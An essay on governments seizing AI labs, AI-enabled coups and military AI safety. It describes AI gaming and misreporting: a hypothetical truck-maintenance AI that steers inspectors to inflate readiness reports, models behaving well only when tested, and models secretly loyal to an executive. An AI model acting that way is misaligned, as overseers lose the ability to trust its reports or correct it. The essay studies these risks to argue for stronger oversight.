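In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect a defence project to reach superintelligence sooner than others but to give it "a distorted value system". They argue that such a project would be faster because an AI working against its creators has to escape and improve itself at the same time, whereas an AI whose owners want power can rely on their help. The armed forces would have less of an advantage than the paper suggests, because a company's AI would also have its owners' help, and companies have better researchers.

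Turchin and Denkenberger's argument about values is stronger. A system tends to solve problems with the tools it has, so an AI that is better at violence than at negotiation will probably choose violence. It might also never disarm, because there is always another possible enemy. They compare this to the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives and then spent a very large share of its resources on weapons. If two armies each built an AI to destroy the other's side, the combined effect could be much the same as that of one AI built to kill everyone.

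They also describe failures that don't require superintelligence. An AI that plans strategy might tell commanders "to strike first now or lose forever". An early warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, and people might find the mistake harder to recognise than one made by simpler equipment. An AI that designs weapons could succeed too well, as nuclear scientists did when they moved from atomic bombs to far more powerful hydrogen bombs.

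Most of the evidence for distorted values is historical analogy. The analogy applies better to a system trained mainly to plan and fight wars than to a general model that an army also uses. After a takeover, the Pentagon might leave most of a model's training alone and add military skills at the end. Nobody knows how much adding those skills would change the model's behaviour in non-military tasks, and the people best able to find out might have left.

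Turchin and Denkenberger also worry about who would be willing to launch the first superintelligence. If most people who could launch it held back, the one who went ahead would probably be unusually fond of risk and power. This concern applies to chief executives as well as generals. A takeover would replace one small group of decision-makers with another, so it would make the project safer only if the new group were more cautious.

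### Machines loyal to one person

Even dictators depend on soldiers who can refuse orders. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups, including in established democracies.

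One way is to make AI openly loyal to a leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army is hurrying to replace soldiers with robots as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

A chief executive who has replaced most employees with obedient AI could also tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually to the systems that an army buys. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they have an opportunity to act on it. Testers might not find such a loyalty if the project's technology was much better than their own.

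A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a takeover of the government. It would not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

A government takeover could make a coup by a chief executive less likely, since officials would be watching. But merging the labs would also remove competitors with models good enough to check the leading one, and would give people who already command an army access to the best systems. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single leading project. It advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other dangers require it, and to protect any central project against coups. Its essay on a single Western project, however, calls the overall effect very unclear and tentatively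 guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, letting no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and training all of it to follow the law. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" seems compatible with that training, because a coup is illegal, but somebody has to decide what the law permits. An AI trained to accept the Pentagon's reading of the law might obey an order to surround a parliament, because the order would probably come with a legal opinion saying it was lawful.

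### A company stronger than states

Leaving a lab alone is also dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers what happens if the leading company is a few months ahead when AI takes over AI research. Its systems might soon be so much better than everyone else's that the police and army would depend on the company to protect them from AI, including the company's own. If the models secretly obeyed the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best models private and use them to develop weapons that threatened the armed forces.

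Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves less time for alignment. She is more interested in two other remedies. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that. An outside body would have to check compliance with both requirements.

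The first remedy may not be enough. A buyer with the same model but a thousandth of the chips would still be far weaker than the company, and selling access to a dangerous model creates the problem officials were trying to stop in June. The second would help no matter who controlled the lab, because an AI that follows the law over a chief executive's orders could also follow it over a president's.

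Some people think only public ownership would be enough. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to take it from its owners without paying them. He points out that researchers at AI companies openly discuss the possibility that their work will kill everyone, while the public can't see inside the labs to judge whether they are right. Nobody elected the executives who decide how much risk is acceptable. Ackerman therefore sees the issue as whether the people or a few rich owners are sovereign.

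That is a strong objection to private control, but his method could defeat his purpose. He distrusts the labs partly because they are becoming part of the national security state, yet he wants to take them over with the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon has already threatened to use against one of them. Taking the companies without compensation would also conflict with the Fifth Amendment.

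Adam Thierer opposes every kind of government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in them. Thierer argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who own part of an industry end up choosing its winners for political reasons. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

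His objection is mostly about innovation, but a slow government project could also help or harm safety. It would give alignment researchers more time if no rival was close behind. If China was close behind, the slowness would reduce *D* and leave the officials in charge less room for caution. Ordinary rules also work best when people can see the harm and correct it afterwards, which may be impossible during the critical moment.

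Other supporters of public control want something very different from a Pentagon project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if whoever builds AGI first could end up governing the world, governments should lead the first project instead of a company. It recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary arrangement and offer countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty is safe. Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that would start with a pilot project and later seek agreements with adversaries.

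Either arrangement would be more legitimate than a company acting alone, and allies could object if one government tried to misuse the technology. A rival might find a coalition that shared the benefits less threatening than an American military programme. The main difficulty is that such institutions might, in Belfield's view, take years or decades to build, whereas a frightened president could send officials into a lab the same day.

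### Seven safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to make a centralised government AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AI development. A military organisation could easily accept some of them, but would probably resist the ones that limit its commanders.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Would a military accept it? |
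|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can formally dissent | Reporting yes, protected dissent less readily |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can stop a training run | Probably for an hour, not for months |
| Oversight board | Civilian experts can block training or internal use | Only if Congress required it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the rules and estimate the danger | Probably, if the findings stayed secret |
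| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for crises | Yes |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check treaties | Yes, as a separate project |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do | Reluctantly, and least of all in a close race |

Militaries are already used to urgent reporting. The American government's CRITIC system, which sends critical intelligence to the president, cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version for dangerous AI abilities. Dissent is harder, because a junior researcher may need to tell a general that a project the general favours is unsafe. The proposed process for dissent is based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel hears technical objections, ideally without anyone from the objector's chain of command.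 Someone else could present the case to keep the objector anonymous.

Any technical worker could also ask a designated colleague to stop a training run. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The worker would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. An army could accept the first hour, since any soldier on a firing range can already call a ceasefire. It would worry more about a spy stopping the work repeatedly, a drawback Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges.

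The board is the most important safeguard and probably the hardest for the Pentagon to accept. Before training a model or putting it to work inside the project, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. By contrast, the physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 were not full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations.

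Congress has put civilians in charge of a military technology before. It moved the atomic bomb programme from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947, but by then the war was over and the Army had already used the bomb. A president who seized a lab at the critical moment might not wait for Congress to create a civilian board.

Inspectors general already audit the Pentagon, so a special inspector general for AI would be familiar, although few auditors understand AI. The team that estimates risk would be separate from the people who decide how much risk to take, who have a reason to prefer low estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the geopolitics division kept apart from the builders, who could use exaggerated reports of Chinese progress to justify going faster. The division's plans would include telling China if the American project paused, and ideally showing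 it evidence of the danger. Officers would be happy to write these plans but might be horrified at carrying them out.

The verification project would fit in an Energy Department laboratory, where its staff would need less secrecy. American and Soviet scientists set a good precedent for cooperation in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions. Chips that can enforce an agreement may take several years to develop and install, so the work would have to start well before a takeover to be of much use.

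Limits on automated research would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a hard limit on how much AI can speed up research. A commander who believed China had no such limit would be under great pressure to abandon the limit.

Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model far more capable than today's, and the proposal acknowledges that following its rules would probably mean pausing and delaying AGI. A government that took over a lab because it feared the lab's model might tolerate the delay, but one that did so to beat China would be less likely to, because it would have to let a civilian board stop the project while a rival kept going.

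## Whether military institutions can understand AI safety

An officer who took over a lab would sooner or later face a researcher who wanted to stop the work. The officer's response would depend on four things:

1. whether officers can grasp the problem
2. whether their own experts tell them about it
3. whether their incentives let them act on what they hear
4. whether their idea of safety includes alignment.

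Armies have long experience of making dangerous equipment safe. They mostly consider it safe if it works reliably, enemies can't get into it and it obeys commands. An AI could meet all these standards and still have the wrong goals.

Suppose an army trains an AI to keep 1,000 trucks ready for war, and rewards it for the number that units report as ready. In a year of trials the reported figure rises from 700 to 900, and inspectors confirm it by checking a sample of trucks. Security staff find no tampering. The AI carries out every order and shuts down when told to. But it has learned to pursue good reports, and during the trials the easiest way to get them was to repair trucks. The army then lets the AI schedule the inspections too. The AI begins sending inspectors to trucks it has just repaired, and the reported figure stays at 900 while only 600 trucks would start.

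Even if the officers in this example were intelligent, well advised and free to cancel the project, they would still have approved it, because their tests measured what the AI did while other people controlled the evidence. To find the problem, they would have had to test how the AI behaved when it could fool them.

### The arguments of 2002 and 2011

Yudkowsky's 2002 message *Military Friendly AI* warned of commanders wanting a docile tool, but it was mostly a concession to Stephen Reed, who thought that researchers could build friendly AI on a military project. Yudkowsky would have liked to disagree but could see no reason why fighting would corrupt an AI. He thought that an AI that had fought in an unjust war while young should later recognise the mistake and get over it.

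He worried more about what would happen when the AI began making its own moral judgements. If the Singularity Institute sold an AI for targeting advertisements and the AI refused to promote cigarettes, he wrote, the institute would refund the customer and celebrate. An army whose AI refused to fight a particular war would probably try to persuade it to fight, and might alter it if that failed. Either response could damage the AI's ability to correct its own mistakes. He didn't know whether anyone could explain this to a general, though he admitted he was an outsider. He thought a company could do the same harm.

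The argument assumes that a refusal shows good judgement. But an AI that refuses to fight because the war is unjust may look just like one that refuses because training gave it strange goals. A commander who wants to be able to correct a disobedient AI is therefore partly right, even from an alignment perspective. However, it would be a mistake to train the refusal away without finding out what caused it.

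In a 2011 online discussion, people argued over whether governments were too stupid to see what advanced AI would mean. One participant thought the responsible departments, such as the NSA, no doubt understood already, but was unsure whether senior commanders took their own scientists seriously and whether the scientists' proposals won approval from above. The same person guessed that the NSA would keep any superintelligence it built secret and locked in a basement, which suggests that even someone who trusted the agencies' experts could treat safety as a matter of confinement.

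### What cadets and officers trust

The best evidence on whether officers can grasp the risks of AI comes from experiments with narrow military tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

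When people could check the answer by eye, civilians followed wrong advice from the AI 9 per cent of the time and cadets 3.9 per cent. The cadets also knew more about AI and worried more about its dangers. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so the cadets' training had not made them better at recognising good advice. The comparison is imperfect because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

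Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Giving weight to testing is sensible if the testing is sound. But if a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, officers who had learned to rely on test results might trust it more than careless officers would.

Senior officers are more sceptical. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Lushenko (2024) acknowledges in *Trust but verify* that the sample did not represent the armed forces as a whole, but future generals and admirals come from these colleges. Each officer rated nine randomly generated descriptions of an AI that the Army might use in a large war. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

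| Feature of the AI | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared with a human | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

It made little difference whether the description said that China or Russia had adopted the same technology. This is mildly encouraging, since a race is expected to make people careless. However, in a separate survey experiment at the same colleges, officers trusted AI more if they thought other countries' adoption forced America to follow.

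Nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes also rated such descriptions in November 2023. They trusted AI more than their future commanders did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

Lushenko defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. None of the nine features he varied concerned what the AI was trying to do. The results show that officers want accurate machines, human control and legal oversight, which is much better than blind faith, but leave open how an officer would react to a researcher who said that a system with excellent test results might be deceiving everyone.

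### Who would tell them

The armed forces have few people who could give that warning. Pfaff (2023) says in *Trusting AI* that experts on the atomic bomb worked within the defence department, whereas most AI experts work in companies and universities. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the Manhattan Project's physicists also came from universities, but the Army employed them by the time it needed their expertise. Even then, officials did not always listen, and they set aside the advice of Leo Szilard and the Franck Report on using the bomb.

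The Pentagon can recruit outside experts quickly if a senior official backs the effort. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Its six founding members were not AI experts, so they recruited outsiders and had people label more than 150,000 images. Analysts were using the first software about six months after the project was funded. Dominic Cummings, later chief adviser to the British prime minister, argued in *On the referendum #31* that the Pentagon's main obstacle had been its own bureaucracy rather than the technology.

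Maven's experts had to make a tool work, and the analysts who used it could see when it failed. An expert who thinks a working tool should stay switched off has a harder job, because the users may be happy with it.

Some military researchers do study the harder problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run programmes on explaining AI decisions, on proving that autonomous systems will behave safely and on defending them against deceptive inputs. It has also funded at least one small project in basic alignment research. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, written for an Air Force fellowship, scores language models for military use on character, competence and control, and concludes that there are "no saints, but some serious contenders". Character is close to what alignment researchers mean by good goals, but a test of character shows only how a model behaves during the test.

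The office that would have to apply such research faces cuts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. Senators want the same office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt.

### Reactors, bombs and locks

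Nuclear technology offers the best evidence on whether an armed force can put safety first for decades. The US Navy reports more than 7,000 combined years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran its reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982, personally interviewed officers before allowing them to work with reactors, and his representatives at shipyards reported directly to him. He also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so other admirals could not easily overrule him. When the Navy twice passed him over for promotion, his supporters in Congress made it reconsider.

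Military discipline alone doesn't explain this record. As head of the programme, Rickover could also delay a ship without losing his job. The Soviet Navy had discipline too, but it hurried its first nuclear submarines into service. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation within weeks.

It also had an easier technical problem than a frontier lab would. Engineers could calculate how a reactor would behave, and a reactor does not behave differently when it is being inspected, as an AI model might.

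Weapon designers have a good safety record as well. American nuclear bombs have to be "one-point safe", which means that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT is below one in a million. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium, but no bomb produced a nuclear explosion.

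At other times, luck helped prevent a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that one simple switch had kept one of its nuclear bombs from exploding. From the early 1970s engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, pressed for better electrical safeguards on older weapons. The Air Force kept some of the weapons that worried them on its alert bombers until 1990.

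Commanders were least willing to accept safeguards that might stop them from firing. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, after members of Congress had found some of the weapons poorly guarded. The locks spread slowly, and the Navy kept its submarine missiles without them throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, which the Air Force later denied.

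The armed forces wanted nuclear bombs that never went off by accident and always went off when ordered. A safer trigger cost money but made accidents less likely, while a lock seemed to risk stopping a bomb from going off when ordered. Officers would probably see a similar difference between kinds of AI safety work. They would welcome research that stopped a drone from attacking its own side, but would be much less pleased with a rule that kept their best model switched off for six months.

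### Near-accidents that nobody reports

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view that a well-run organisation can prevent nuclear accidents. He expected the American record to support this view but found that it mostly didn't.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the alarm for war instead, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

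Sagan found that military commands had concealed some near-accidents or left them out of their official accounts. An officer who reports one may harm their own career and embarrass a superior, while nobody notices if they keep quiet. Investigators also tended to blame the junior person involved, so the design that allowed the mistake often stayed in use. The same could easily happen in a seized lab. If a model deceived its testers once and then behaved well in the next test, the person responsible for the schedule would have a strong incentive to call the deception a glitch.

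An individual officer can understand a machine's limits very well even in an institution that gives nobody a reason to do so. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, discusses Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who received a warning of five American missiles in 1983. Petrov decided that the system was wrong because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly.

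A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would help by creating a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The record would be useful only if people reported honestly, and Sagan's findings suggest that they would need protection from blame to do so.

### The hurry of 2026

Incentives in the Pentagon now mostly favour speed. In June Trump directed the armed forces and other national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The department has also pressed its suppliers to drop their own limits on military use, which caused its dispute with Anthropic. The Senate draft that would record near misses also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI.

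The new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer, has a particularly tight schedule. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the deadlines in a one-page memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, though the detailed guidance may cover it.

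This hurry is defensible for cheap drones, because a crash costs little and the next version can fix the fault. Maven's programmers improved their software the same way. But a president would probably pick the officers who succeed at this work to run a seized AI project. They would have learned that delay is the main danger and that mistakes can be tolerated, and the second lesson would be wrong near the critical moment.

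Some officers accept technology they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, randomly gave war-college officers descriptions of different kinds of AI warfare. Support was about 6.5 per cent higher for AI that made battlefield decisions under machine supervision than with a neutral description. Officers also supported this kind of AI more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences. An officer with such doubts would understand a researcher's warning but might still not act on it.

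### What the Pentagon counts as a failure

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version aims partly to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but has never clearly defined the phrase. The revision added ethical principles, and a flowchart and working group to help officials follow the directive, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

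According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 2012 version of the directive lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects that the human operators did not mean to target. This definition would cover a misaligned AI that bombed the wrong building, but not the AI in the truck example, which uses no force. A frontier model in training is not a weapon either, so the directive covers little of the work that would matter most after a takeover.

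According to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS wants the software that links sensors to weapons to count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more AI under the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, criticised the interchangeable use of terms for different degrees of autonomy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

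The Senate draft is more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. These protections are useful against an AI with bad goals because they help whatever causes the system to misbehave. They would help less against an AI that had learned to hide its misbehavior until nobody could intervene.

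Some people in military education have noticed the gap. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the Army War College, observes that the military largely equates trust in AI with reliability, meaning accurate and repeatable results under expected conditions. This works for software that identifies enemy vehicles, since someone can look at the vehicle. It works much less well for a language model that helps plan a campaign, because there may be no correct answer to compare with the model's.

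### A warning in the Chinese Communist Party's journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, described the alignment problem more directly than the American rules do. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on how to respond to the challenges of global AI governance, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect and may even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

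*Qiushi* is a Party journal, not a military one. China's armed forces answer to the Party, so their officers have more reason to read it than American officers have to read a think tank's report. But the essay is not evidence of what those officers believe or how they test their systems. Its passage on military AI covers autonomous weapons, shorter decision times and algorithmic errors that could escalate a conflict, dangers that American officers also recognise.

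The essay also has a diplomatic purpose. It promotes a new international AI organisation in Shanghai and blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. The warning may still be sincere. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. At the least, an officer in Beijing who raised the subject could now quote the Party's journal.

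### The same questions for companies

AI companies understand AI safety best, and no armed force has comparable knowledge. Frontier labs employ many of the world's alignment researchers, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The labs' experts have less influence than this suggests. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. The same month, reporters revealed that the company had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the terms after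 the reports. A military project could silence people more thoroughly by classifying what they knew, and any soldiers working on it could not resign as freely as a company's engineers can.

Executives can feel pressure to hurry from competitors and investors, and officers can feel it from enemies and superiors. An armed force may find it easier to pause a model because it can survive without revenue, while a company loses money every day of the pause. But a general who believes that falling behind will lose a war could be harder to stop than an executive who expects to lose customers.

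AI companies' idea of safety includes both alignment and keeping their models from embarrassing them, and the two can compete for the same staff. The companies also rely on tests that a capable model might recognize as tests, so they too could approve something like the truck AI. They would still be more likely than an army to look for the problem, because some of their staff spend their careers on it.

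Neither militaries nor AI labs have given anyone in AI a position like the one Admiral Rickover held as head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. American law gives his successors eight-year terms, long enough to outlast most of the admirals who might press them to move faster. The people in charge of safety at a lab generally work for the chief executive, who can replace them.

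## What researchers outside the state can do

Researchers who distrust a state's plans for AI have little formal power over the state. They include academics, people at non-profit groups and employees of AI labs the state has not taken over. They can learn from the physicists who tried most of the available ways to influence the state over the atomic bomb, and from the cryptographers who fought the NSA over their own research in the 1970s.

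### Withholding results

A scientist who thinks a discovery is dangerous can keep it secret and ask everyone else close to it to do the same. In 1935, before there was anything to hide, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

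In January 1939 Szilard learned that physicists had split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, who was about to look for the neutrons at Columbia University, answered the same idea with "Nuts!" In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

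Fermi was willing to accept a majority vote, so he gave way in March, after experiments at Columbia had found the neutrons. Within weeks Szilard and his friends had won over two prominent British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington, and the editor of the main American physics journal. Joliot refused. His team thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power research. It had also read a news release that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced the result. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

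A second attempt in 1940 worked much better. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it, and Fermi reluctantly kept the measurement secret. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June 1940, without government involvement, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, which stopped the sensitive ones from being published.

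The physicists' secrecy probably slowed Germany, but it did not keep the bomb from the American government, which built it with their help. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also inferred from the silence in the journals that a project existed.

AI companies have sometimes withheld their work for safety reasons. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, mainly because it feared people would use it to produce fake text. It released the full version that November, after two recent graduates had built and published their own version.

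Szilard needed only a few people to agree to withhold their results, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the decisive experiment. Many more groups may be able to make an AI discovery. If ten labs could each find a new training method, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all ten would do so is 35 per cent. An academic who withholds a safety method also keeps it from a state project that may need it.

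### Hiding or moving abroad

Some early writers thought an AI project could be small enough to hide. In the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one reader worried that a project might need only "a few programmers in a few rooms". The economist James Miller contributed scenes from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president doubts that the CIA can infiltrate a Chinese project that has just twenty engineers. In another, the American team works aboard submarines.

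Physicists moved a nuclear project out of France in June 1940. As German troops advanced, Joliot's colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski escaped to England with about 185 kilograms of heavy water, the deuterium compound their reactor research needed. That was nearly all the heavy water in the world, and it fitted into 26 cans. The move kept the material from Germany, but Halban and Kowarski then worked for another government, Britain's.

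A frontier AI project would be far harder to move or hide. Suppose a group secretly obtained 1,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40 per cent efficiency. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that companies had to report under President Biden's order, would take almost eight years. With 100,000 chips it would take about a month, but the chips and their cooling would draw roughly 150 megawatts. It would be hard for the chipmaker to overlook that many chips, or for the power company to overlook that much demand.

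If a company moves only its staff and headquarters abroad, its old government may still be able to intervene. Manus, a company with Chinese founders that builds AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and within days China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal. Manus did not train frontier models, and a government would have even more reason to stop a company that did.

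People who study alignment mathematically or experiment on small models can still move abroad fairly easily. Moving protects their work from interference at home, but gives them no control over the lab whose model worries them.

### Publishing openly

Researchers can put knowledge beyond any one government's control by publishing it, as cryptographers did in the 1970s. After Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, academics could design strong codes without the NSA's help or permission.

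In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of this research and organised conferences on it, to warn that discussing cryptography with foreigners might break the laws on arms exports. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing out a paper on a new code while lawyers spent several months considering the risk. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers that his students had planned to give, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a tenured professor more easily.

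The government went further in 1978. It used a 1951 law on secret inventions to order George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, not to discuss an encryption device he wanted to patent. A group led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order about a telephone scrambler. Violating such an order was punishable by up to two years in prison. Both men went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders the same year.

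The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried negotiation. In 1981 a committee with members from universities and the agency recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, though they could ignore its requests for changes. Davida, a committee member, dissented. Voluntary review could not stop a paper from spreading once copies had circulated. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by one of Hellman's former students. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

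Cryptographers won partly because a new code could fit in a short paper, and anyone with an ordinary computer could use it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model whose weights anyone can download. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that such models help safety researchers, including his own group, and spread power more widely. But people can strip out the safety training, and nobody can prevent dangerous users from getting a copy.

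A researcher who fears a race should therefore distinguish between publishing ways to make AI more capable and ways to test it. Publishing a way to make AI more capable could help rivals catch up with the leader and leave less time for caution. A good test is much safer to share, although developers could train models to pass it.

Scientists can sometimes work out secret knowledge and publish it. *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania started from the US government's official 1945 account of the atomic bomb project and worked out further details in a series of seminars. They compiled their notes for publication in early 1946, and the book came out in 1948. Outsiders could similarly work out an AI project's training methods, but they could not derive its model's weights from theory.

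### Advice and petitions

Szilard was more successful when he offered the government something it might want. In 1939 he drafted the letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb, and asked Einstein to sign it because Roosevelt knew who Einstein was. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* notes that Szilard and two of his friends then joined the government's uranium committee. The official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), says that the same small group of mostly foreign-born physicists prompted the first attempts both to restrict publication and to get government support.

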